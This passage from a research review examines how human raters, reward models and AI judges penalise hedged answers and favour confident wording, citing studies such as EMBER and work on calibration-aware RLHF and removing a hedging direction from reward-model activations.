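The same paper provides some evidence that training on human preferences reduces hedging. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues put 284 questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 different prompts. When the models weren't asked to express confidence, only about 5% of their answers contained words expressing certainty or uncertainty. Across the prompts that asked for reasoning, confidence or both, 20% of answers contained expressions of certainty and 14% contained hedges. Of the answers with expressions of certainty, 47% were wrong.

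Earlier versions of some of these models used more hedges than strengtheners. OpenAI's original GPT-3 did, as did a version trained on human-written examples, but the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Meta's LLaMA-2 models also shifted from more hedges to more strengtheners after further training, although that training combined RLHF with human-written examples. This suggests that RLHF caused the shift, but comparing a few finished models can't rule out other changes in training.

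Zhou and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant's reward model. They paired questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with answers that contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for openings expressing certainty and −1.86 for those expressing uncertainty.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that plain openings would beat hedges more than 99% of the time and strengtheners 96% of the time. The raters' preferences behind the reward model were far weaker, at most about 55% to 45%, but the comparison isn't fair because the raters saw complete texts that differed in many ways, whereas the reward model scored almost nothing except the marker. This was also a single small model, and larger audits provide better evidence about reward models in general.

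### How readers respond to markers

In their user experiments, Zhou and colleagues measured whether people would rely on an answer, not whether they preferred it. They showed 25 people in the United States 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Each question came with the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's…", but not the answer itself. Participants chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later.

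Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 89% of the time, plain statements 86% of the time and hedged answers 10% of the time. As in the preference data, strengtheners had little or no advantage over plain statements. People seem to treat an answer without a marker as confident, so a model that never expresses doubt will sound confident in every answer.

#### Five confident errors

Three further experiments each had 25 new participants, who saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether Marvin had been right. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. The points didn't affect their pay.

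In the calibrated version, Marvin used strengtheners for correct answers and hedges for wrong ones. Participants made the right decision in 97% of rounds. In the other two versions, Marvin misused markers five times during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the remaining 30.

| Marvin's mistakes in the first 20 rounds | Right decisions, first 20 rounds | Right decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
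| Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Five correct answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

People recovered completely from Marvin's underconfidence but not from its overconfidence, even after 30 calibrated rounds. Zhou and colleagues conclude that early overconfidence can do lasting harm.

They also say that participants relied too much on strengtheners in the early rounds, using 81% of these answers when only 66% were correct. The scoring rules don't support this criticism. Relying on an answer gains points on average whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, so a participant with no other information should have relied on every answer with a strengthener. The reported figures imply that someone who did so, and relied on no hedged answers, would have made the right decision in 15 of the first 20 rounds (75%), almost exactly the rate participants achieved.

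The later harm seems to have come mostly from too little trust. Participants who had seen the overconfident errors relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the comparison setting. In the last 30 rounds, about half of the answers were confident and right and half were hedged and wrong, so relying on 9% of the hedged answers would explain only 4 or 5 of the 14 percentage points of wrong decisions. The rest must have come from rejecting correct, confident answers, which means participants were still penalizing Marvin for its earlier overconfidence after its confident answers had become correct.

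The groups were small. Zhou and colleagues also excluded the worst-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, which probably makes people look somewhat better at using markers than they are.

### Newer models and raters

The penalty for hedges also appears in newer studies, but its size varies a lot. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the first Marvin experiment with phrases written by more recent models. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and also tested everyone in English.

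Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 66% of the time in English, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment. They did so 55% of the time in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. This time they relied on plain statements more than on answers with strengtheners. As before, they relied less on answers with hedges. In Japanese, they relied more on answers with every kind of marker, including hedges, than they did in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so Japanese readers may see "I think" as a weaker sign of doubt.

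#### Preferences in seven datasets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. A neural network found recurring differences between paired answers, and a language model described each one. The researchers used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

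| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1 |

Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The gap may be larger here because the feature is broader, combining uncertainty with deflection. Human users rather than chatbots wrote the Reddit answers, so they show what readers like but not how readers treat AI.

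The PRISM results point the other way. Its organizers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects, such as abortion and religion, with 21 models. Raters disliked definitive opinions on these subjects, but they also disliked answers that declined to give an opinion (−14 points). They seem to have wanted a balanced answer with some substance. People may penalize doubt less, or even welcome it, when they think a question has no settled answer.

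Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so their results are less likely to reflect a preference for correct answers. But the results are little evidence of how raters treat hedged factual claims. The researchers also point out that the features are only correlated with the raters' choices.

#### Hedges added by design

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test, because it compares how often people accepted an AI partner's contributions with and without a hedge. When the experimenters hedged all the wrong contributions and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed (79% and 74%).

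The results were less encouraging when the system itself chose where to hedge. About 69% of its hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of the correct contributions it mistakenly hedged fell from 87% to 49%. But none of the differences in this version of the experiment was statistically significant, so the true drop could be much smaller.

The effect of showing uncertainty can depend on how it is shown. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on decisions made with AI help. People agreed with the AI more often when uncertainty was marked on individual words or parts of words. Showing uncertainty for the answer as a whole made them less confident in their own final answers. The first result resembles the finding that numerical ranges can make advice more persuasive. Perhaps detailed marking increases agreement because it suggests that the system can detect where it might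 be wrong.

#### Studies that ask a different question

Some recent studies of hedged answers measure how confident or assertive the wording sounds, not whether people prefer it. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), crowdworkers used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how confident phrases from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models sounded. Terranova and colleagues collected similar ratings in seven languages, and Ghafouri and colleagues asked 467 Americans to rate assertiveness. A reader can recognize that "I think" expresses doubt without liking the answer any less.

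In *MetaFaith* (2025), three graduate students compared sets of answers and chose the one that communicated the model's confidence or uncertainty more helpfully. This instruction gave them a reason to reward a well-placed hedge. Ordinary raters lack that reason because their instructions usually mention only quality or helpfulness.

### Whether the ratings reflect real preferences

All of this evidence depends on ratings reflecting what raters actually think. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

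Some PRISM raters happened to rate the same exchange more than once. One scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined 44 such cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them and had constructed one on the spot in 14.

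It is unclear how often raters score nearly identical exchanges inconsistently. The paper reports that 136 of 683 such pairs in PRISM (20%) received scores at least 15 points apart. But it also reports that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, and that the average difference across all pairs was 24 points, which fits 56% better than 20%.

Random ratings would make any bias against hedged answers look smaller. If raters with a real preference choose the plain answer over an equally good hedged one 60% of the time, but a fifth of all choices are random, the plain answer will be chosen 58% of the time overall. If half the choices are random, that falls to 55%. The weak preferences in the data that Zhou and colleagues examined are therefore compatible with a stronger bias among attentive raters.

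Preferences formed on the spot could have the opposite effect. In a second dataset, raters scored how harmful prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing. If wording can matter this much when the content is so serious, it may easily determine which of two equally correct answers a rater prefers, since the rater has few other differences to judge by.

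Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A reversal rate measured on obvious errors should therefore be more reliable than a tie preference. But their examples concern greetings, values and harm rather than hedged facts, so they can't show how unstable the bias against hedges is. To find out, researchers would need to show the same raters the same pairs of hedged and plain answers twice.

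### The human baseline

People tend to prefer plain answers to hedged ones, but how strongly depends on what else they can see. In the preference data, where answers differed in many ways, plain answers beat hedged ones in roughly 52–55% of pairs. In HH-RLHF the figure was about 57%, though the feature measured there also included evasive answers. The effect of hedging alone would be smaller if the hedged answers were also worse in other ways, and larger if many of the ratings were random.

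The Marvin experiment suggests a much higher figure for short factual answers. Suppose a rater chooses the answer they would rely on, and flips a coin if they would rely on both or neither. Participants relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on hedged ones 10% of the time, so the rater would choose the plain statement 88% of the time. This is probably too high for ordinary ratings, because the participants saw only the opening words. Raters who see "It is 53" next to "I think it is 53" can tell that both give the same answer.

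A reasonable baseline is therefore that human raters choose a plain answer over an equally good hedged one between just above 50% and nearly 90% of the time. The rate is toward the lower end for long answers and possibly well above it for short ones. An AI judge that chose the plain answer 70% of the time could be more biased than people on long answers and less biased on short ones.

The baseline for strengtheners, such as "I am certain", is more precise. Raters chose them over plain statements about 45–48% of the time in the preference data, and the same calculation from the Marvin experiment gives about 52%. An AI judge that clearly favors "I am certain it is 53" over "It is 53" would therefore differ from the people in these studies.

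None of these studies gives a human reversal rate. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that the rate could be high when raters don't check the facts, since its raters missed most of the errors in assertive answers. When people have a reference answer, as in EMBER, a hedge hardly affects their accuracy.

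## Tests of reward models trained on human preferences

If raters even slightly prefer confident answers, a system that uses a reward model's scores can end up choosing the confident answer every time.

### How a slight preference becomes a fixed rule

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that raters choose answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

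Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers and choose the more confident one 55% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that the difference between two answers' scores matches the log-odds of the raters' choices as closely as possible. Here the log-odds are ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, so confident answers end up scoring about 0.20 higher than hedged ones.

That gap of 0.20 describes the raters accurately. The distortion comes from how developers use the scores. When two answers are otherwise tied, people choose the confident one 55% of the time, but a system that always takes the higher-scoring answer chooses it 100% of the time.

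A 0.2-point advantage for confident wording rarely matters when the reward model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If correctness adds 2 points, equivalent to raters picking the correct answer 88% of the time, a hedged correct answer scores 1.8 points higher than a confident wrong one. But when the model can't distinguish them, the wording determines which answer scores higher. This happens mostly on hard questions, where readers would benefit most from a hedge.

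Reinforcement learning can exploit the gap as well, although a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for where this process ends. For two wordings of the same answer, it reduces to:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model initially uses the confident wording half the time, and the gap is 0.20. Training raises that share to 55% if β is 1, 88% if β is 10, and 98% if β is 20. Of these values, only a β of 1 reproduces the raters' own preference. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained two models with penalties equivalent to β values of 20 and 100, though in practice training may stop well before it reaches the end point the formula describes.

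### Confidence scores attached to answers

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favor stated confidence even when it carries no information. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. They drew the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. An instruction before each question asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, so that the number would make sense.

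Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one. This happened with both the better and the worse answers. The strength of the bias varied between the models, which included ArmoRM, built on Meta's Llama 3, and a version of Tulu 2 that was trained directly on preference data but can also score answers. When the better answer carried a low confidence number and the worse answer a high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without the numbers.

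The bias weakened but persisted when the researchers removed the instruction asking for a rating. The instruction may have inflated the main result, perhaps because it made the number look like a grade for the answer.

Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contain confidence scores, so raters can't have directly taught the reward models to prefer a score of 9 to a score of 2. The models must have generalized from something else, such as raters' reactions to confident wording or the way people use high numbers in ordinary text.

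#### Two ways to correct the reward

The first fix retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence scores. Training favors the high-confidence copy of the better answer in each pair and the low-confidence copy of the worse answer.

The second fix leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during reinforcement learning. It removes the confidence score from the answer, scores what remains, and compares the result with a running average:

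reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the bare answer and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the model claims 90% confidence, an answer scoring 1 point above average gains another 0.8, and one scoring 1 point below average loses another 0.8. This resembles the penalty for confident errors in the earlier examples, except that it applies to answers with below-average scores, which may still be correct.

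Leng and colleagues tried both fixes on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives Llama's results, averaged over six sets of questions that it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar stated confidence. The last column shows how often a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 50% means stated confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

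| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Right answer had higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51% | 43 | 55% |
| Standard RLHF | 54% | 41 | 55% |
| RLHF that asks for confidence, original reward model | 54% | 46 | 51% |
| The same, with the retrained reward model | 54% | 37 | 56% |
| The same, with the adjusted reward | 54% | 33 | 54% |

The third row is the best evidence that a biased reward model makes the trained model overconfident, because the last three versions differ mainly in the reward. With the original reward model, Llama learned to claim nearly full confidence on every question. On grade-school math, it was right 10.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 89.5 points, the same error it would have if it always claimed 100% confidence.

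Standard RLHF did less damage to calibration. Leng and colleagues say it worsens calibration, and it usually did for Mistral when the model answered directly. But Llama's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across tests with and without written reasoning, mostly because Llama became more accurate while its stated confidence stayed near the maximum. On math with written reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points, so average stated confidence must have been about 99% before and after.

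Both fixes lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy much, but most of the error remained. They mostly lowered the model's confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so they did little to help a reader tell the two apart, as the last column shows. The design of the second fix may be partly responsible. Its reward is linear in stated confidence, so the best strategy is always to state 0 or 10, whereas the Brier score rewards honest probabilities.

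A version of the first fix worked better on a Mistral model trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When this model wrote out its reasoning, its average calibration error fell from 33 to 18 points, and right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 66% of the time, up from 56%. Further training on the same answers without the confidence scores resulted in an error of 24 points and a rate of 61%, so the extra data accounted for roughly half of the improvement.

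### Hedges in front of answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on hedged wording itself. Three came from Skywork, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking, and one came from AllenAI. The fifth was an older, smaller model from OpenAssistant, whose reward model Zhou and colleagues had tested with opening phrases.

The researchers took about 27,000 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer in two ways. The plain version was "The answer is" followed by the option. The hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

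They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank the four possibilities in this order:

1. correct and plain
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and plain

Under this ordering, a hedge makes a correct answer slightly worse and a wrong answer slightly better, but correctness always matters more.

All five models departed from it. The table gives their results, averaged over the four sets of questions. The third column is the reversal rate, and the last two give the accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged, before and after a correction.

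| Reward model | Chose plain wrong over hedged wrong | Chose plain wrong over hedged correct | Accuracy lost (points) | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 66% | 60% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 95% | 72% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 87% | 47% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 95% | 54% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 74% | 48% | 22.6 | 0.5 |

The average loss in accuracy was 22.6 points. The rest of each reversal rate consists of errors the model would have made without the hedging. Skywork's Qwen 8B model, for example, chose the wrong answer 47% of the time when the correct one was hedged, but would have done so about 24% of the time anyway. OpenAssistant's model had the smallest loss, partly because it did no better than chance even on plain answers.

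On average, every model preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception on any set of questions was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which has believable wrong options. It preferred the hedged wrong answer there 63% of the time. A model can't be expected to prefer the hedged version if it can't detect that the answer is wrong, but the four newer models picked the right plain answer roughly 60% to 75% of the time, so they could often have detected the error.

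The tie preferences were as extreme as the Bradley–Terry argument predicts. When the Skywork models ranked the plain answers correctly, they scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

Length may explain part of the penalty, because the hedge adds seven words. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues found that the newer models penalize long answers. AllenAI's model preferred a correct math solution to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was verbose. That test added about 300 words, so seven words should matter much less, though they more than double the length of a very short answer. Comparing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would show how much of the penalty is due to doubt.

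#### Removing the hedging direction

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its final layer turns that list into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for several hundred hedged answers and for the plain versions of those answers, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives the direction in which hedging moves the activations.

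The correction removes the part of an answer's activations that lies along that direction. If an answer had the activations (3, 4) and hedging moved only the first number, the corrected activations would be (0, 4). The final layer then scores the answer without that information. The correction works on finished reward models without retraining.

After the correction, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and it slightly raised accuracy for two models. The reversal rate of Skywork's Llama model fell from 54% to 28%, close to its error rate on plain answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

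The corrected models still reacted to hedges, and the reaction partly depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer, as it should. When a model had ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one, but when it had ranked them wrongly, it scored the hedged version higher on average.

The correction also affected ordinary answers. Fein and colleagues collected 257 RewardBench 2 cases in which the correction changed the model's choice, and had GPT-5.1 rate from 1 to 10 how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, and the previously preferred ones averaged 2.40.

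But removing too much can do harm. In another test, the researchers labeled correct answers "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" and checked which label each reward model preferred. Skywork's Llama model tended to prefer higher confidence on questions it could answer (a correlation of 0.35). Fully removing the confidence directions reduced this correlation to 0.13, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model. Some of the information along these directions is useful, so a developer would need to tune the correction for each model.

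These tests measured the reward models' scores, so they don't show whether a chatbot trained with a corrected reward model would hedge more often or in the right places.

### Are human raters the source?

Many writers attribute reward models' bias against expressions of uncertainty to the human raters. *The Polite Liar* (2025), for example, argues that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty and that reward models learn this bias from the preference data. Zhou and colleagues' results give this some support, since both the raters and the reward model they studied disfavored hedges.

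The size of the effect is harder to explain. A preference of 52% to 55% for plain answers corresponds to a score gap of about 0.08 to 0.20. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's Qwen 8B model scored the better answers an average of 10.7 points above the worse ones. Scores for multiple-choice answers may be much closer together, but a penalty of 0.20 would still be unlikely to reverse nearly a third of the model's correct choices, as adding the hedge did.

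The raters may have had a stronger preference on short factual answers. The earlier calculation from the Marvin experiment gave 88% for plain statements, or a gap of 2 points. Training can also widen the gaps. If each pair has only one label and the model can tell the two answers apart, a wider gap keeps improving the fit, even when another rater might have chosen differently.

Reward models trained on preference data can also learn a bias that the raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset. When only one of two answers in the data used jargon, that answer was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, about as slight a preference as the one against hedges. The researchers then rewrote answers to add jargon, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked people to compare the versions.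 The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of these pairs.

Jargon probably did well in the original data partly because it appeared in answers that were better in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, including length and vagueness. The features' correlation with people's choices on the rewritten pairs averaged −0.12, but their correlation with the reward models' choices averaged +0.36. Hedges weren't among the features tested. The vague answers made broad claims without expressing doubt, so the results don't mean that reward models give higher scores to answers that express uncertainty.

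There are at least three other possible sources of the bias against hedges.

#### Pretraining text

Reward models usually start as language models pretrained on text. If people who write "I'm not sure, but" online are wrong more often, a model could associate hedges with weak answers before it is trained on any preference data.

Christian and colleagues showed that reward models can inherit values from the language models they are built on. They had reward models score every possible one-token reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

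To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. The difference between the Llama and Gemma models was largest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. With one collection of data, about 100,000 preference pairs largely removed it. But another team's reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs.

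The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough version of this comparison for hedges. Skywork's two 8B models share a training process but start from different models, and they lost 23.1 and 27.1 points of accuracy. The Skywork and AllenAI models built on Llama 8B start from the same model but had different preference training, and they lost 27.1 and 22.6 points. Neither difference changed the average loss much.

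The same two Llama models differed far more in how they treated wrong answers. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI's model preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time, while Skywork's preferred it only 8% of the time. Training after pretraining can therefore greatly change how a model reacts to hedges, even if some of that reaction comes from pretraining.

#### AI-labeled preferences

Some preference data come from AI judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating such data, includes instructions for an AI rater that grades honesty. The instructions list "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty and treat an answer without such signs as confident. A correct, confident answer gets a high grade, while an answer with mistakes can get a higher grade than it otherwise would if it includes a precise statement of where it may be wrong.

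These instructions would, by design, make the AI rater prefer plain correct answers. If the rater could recognize mistakes, they would also make it prefer hedged wrong answers, which is the opposite of what the five reward models showed. The rater's preferences could explain those results only if it missed many mistakes or disliked hedges for some other reason.

Human and AI labels are also hard to separate in practice. The title of the paper on the data behind Skywork's newer models refers to "human-AI synergy", so a bias in those models isn't necessarily a human bias.

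#### Data curation

Developers often keep only pairs in which one answer is clearly better, which can strengthen the link between hedging and losing. Suppose plain answers are right 70% of the time and hedged answers 50%. Raters always choose a correct answer over a wrong one and otherwise choose at random, so they have no bias against hedges. Plain answers then win 60% of all pairs. If the developer keeps only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, plain answers win 70%, and the score gap a reward model could learn from the wording alone rises from 0.41 to 0.85.

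A reward model that often can't tell whether an answer is correct will instead judge by whether the answer is hedged, much as a listener who can't check a claim relies on the speaker's tone.

The length results suggest that curating data can even reverse a bias. OpenAssistant's older model strongly favored verbose answers. Developers of the newer models curated their data to remove that preference, and Fein and colleagues found that those models penalize verbosity. Since hedges add words, trying to discourage padding could also have discouraged hedging, though nobody has shown that it did.

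### Experiments that could identify the source

It would be useful to compare how a pretrained model, the same model after instruction training, and a reward model built from it score the same plain and hedged answers. If the pretrained model already scored hedged answers lower, human raters couldn't be the only source of the bias against hedging. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison between earlier and later models, but they measured how often the models wrote hedges rather than how they scored them.

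A second approach is to swap training data between models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes this design for other cognitive biases, whose origin *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had left open. Researchers take two pretrained models and train each one separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. A bias comes from pretraining if it stays with the pretrained model whichever data is used, and from the later training if it follows the data.

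The most direct test would retrain reward models on altered preference data. For each pair in which one answer has a hedge, researchers could add a copy that moves the hedge to the other answer and keeps the original choice. Hedging would then say nothing about which answer won. They could also replace the human labels with AI labels, or restore the pairs that curation had removed. The explanations make different predictions:

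| Main source | Pretrained model as judge | Reward model after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Little or no penalty for hedges | Penalty disappears when hedges are balanced, returns with human labels |
| Pretraining text | Clear penalty | Penalty persists when hedges are balanced |
| AI labels | Little or no penalty | Penalty is much larger with AI labels than with human ones |
| Data curation | Little or no penalty | Penalty shrinks when the removed pairs return |

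Several sources could contribute at once, so researchers would need to consider the size of each change as well as its direction. They would also need enough balanced pairs, because Christian and colleagues found that a small amount of preference data leaves much of the starting model's bias in place.

None of these studies ran either the judging comparison or the balanced retraining for hedges. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to the balanced retraining, but for other features. They added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, and disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Leng and colleagues also retrained a reward model, which changed how it treats confidence scores. But both teams trained against the bias, and such training can reduce a bias without showing what caused it.

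## Tests of AI judges on reworded answers, with people for comparison

Many AI judges are general-purpose language models rather than reward models. To test them for the confidence heuristic, researchers take an answer they know is right or wrong, add "I am certain" or "I'm not sure", and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

Adding a hedge can spoil the test by changing the claim as well as the tone. For example, "I don't know, it could be 53" barely answers the question. Some judges also change a few verdicts after any rewording, so the number of changed verdicts means little unless most of the changes go in the same direction.

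### How EMBER works

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Dongryeol Lee and four colleagues introduced EMBER, a two-part test of AI judges. In the first part, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and one answer to mark, and may reply only "Yes" or "No". The 2,000 answers to be marked came from GPT-4 and New Bing, Microsoft's AI search assistant, and people had already marked about 85% of them as correct.

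In the second part, the judge sees a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions, such as "Convert 5 seconds to milliseconds", and chooses between them without a reference answer. It sees every pair in both orders.

GPT-4o inserted the markers, choosing from the 20 strengtheners and 20 hedges that language models had used most often in the earlier study of Marvin, the AI agent that answered questions about capitals. It used each about as often as those models had. The researchers checked the results by hand and edited 2% to 4% of them.

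The five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

### Marking one answer against a reference

The table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
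| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Every judge accepted plain answers most often, then answers with strengtheners, then hedged ones.

The GPT-4-turbo row differs from the main results that Lee and colleagues published. Those show GPT-4-turbo's accuracy rising from 86.5% to 88.5% after hedging, and the researchers describe it as an exception that prefers answers with markers. But their separate results for the two sources of questions show its accuracy on correct answers falling after hedging, from 84.5% to 81.0% for one source and from 98.0% to 95.1% for the other. The table combines these separate results. The published main results seem to have swapped GPT-4-turbo's scores for correct and incorrect answers.

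GPT-4o's loss of 19 points is hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence. On the trivia questions, it accepted 98.4% of the plain correct answers but only 76.7% of the hedged ones. In the earlier worked example, a hedge could overturn a verdict only if the judge was less than 75% sure, and a judge this accurate with a reference answer ought to be very sure. GPT-4o also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged (88.6%, up from 82.1%), so like Llama-3-8B, it was stricter with hedged answers, both correct and wrong.

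Some of the hedges may deserve a penalty, though. About a quarter of them were "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" or "not be entirely accurate", which a strict examiner could take as withdrawing the answer. If GPT-4o had rejected every answer with one of these phrases and treated the other hedges like plain statements, it would have lost about 23 points, more than it actually lost. Rejecting these answers can't account for all of Llama-3-8B's 47-point loss. Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points, so it must have accepted most of them.

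The penalty also depended on who had written the answer. On New Bing's correct answers, hedging cost GPT-4o 6.6 points and Llama-3-8B 25.8.

### Choosing between two answers

In the pairwise part of EMBER, we can calculate how often each judge picked the wrong answer.

| Judge | Both answers plain | Correct hedged, wrong plain | Correct hedged, wrong with a strengthener |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 11.7% | 9.7% |
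| GPT-4-turbo | 7.1% | 13.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.5% | 28.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 22.7% | 42.0% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.0% | 53.2% | 47.8% |

The last two columns are reversal rates, and the column before them gives the errors each judge made without any markers. Hedging the correct answer therefore added 5 points of error for GPT-4o and 30 for Llama-3-8B.

The wrong answer misled all five judges less often when it contained a strengthener than when it was plain. In the human ratings, people also slightly preferred plain statements to ones with strengtheners, so for both people and these judges, sounding confident mostly means not hedging.

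Hedging both answers left accuracy almost unchanged because the penalties for hedging canceled out. Llama-3-8B still changed its verdict on 22% of these pairs, about half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Small judges' verdicts can therefore be unstable under rewording even without an overall preference for confidence.

Lee and colleagues also tested how hedging affects a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers hedged GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. This 36-point drop is about twice the drop with the same judge when exactly one answer was correct. In this comparison, both answers could be correct, or neither, so the judge would often have to choose based on wording.

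A real model would probably lose less, since it would hedge only some of its answers. It could also gain from hedging wrong answers if the judge recognized them as wrong. But a developer who relied on this judge could easily conclude that teaching a model to express doubt had made it worse.

#### Does a reference answer protect the judge?

A judge with a reference answer can check the facts directly, so an answer's confidence should affect its verdict less. This was true of three of the five judges. Llama-3-70B lost 3 points to hedging when it marked GPT-4's correct answers against a reference, and 16.5 when it chose between two answers without one. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo also lost less with the reference. But GPT-4o lost 19 points with it and 5 without it, and Llama-3-8B lost 47 with it and 30 without it.

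These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the reference, because the two parts of EMBER also used different questions and formats. The format could explain GPT-4o's result. A judge grading a single answer as correct or incorrect may mark it incorrect because it contains "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", whereas if the same judge must choose between two answers, a correct answer with that phrase is still better than a wrong one.

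A cleaner experiment would use the same answers four times, pointwise and pairwise, with and without the reference.

### The human control

To find out whether people react the same way, Lee and colleagues recruited nine proficient English speakers through a university's online community. Three marked 100 plain answers, three marked the same answers with strengtheners added, and three marked them with hedges added. All nine had the reference answers. Accuracy was almost identical for all three versions, and the researchers concluded that people don't share the AI judges' bias.

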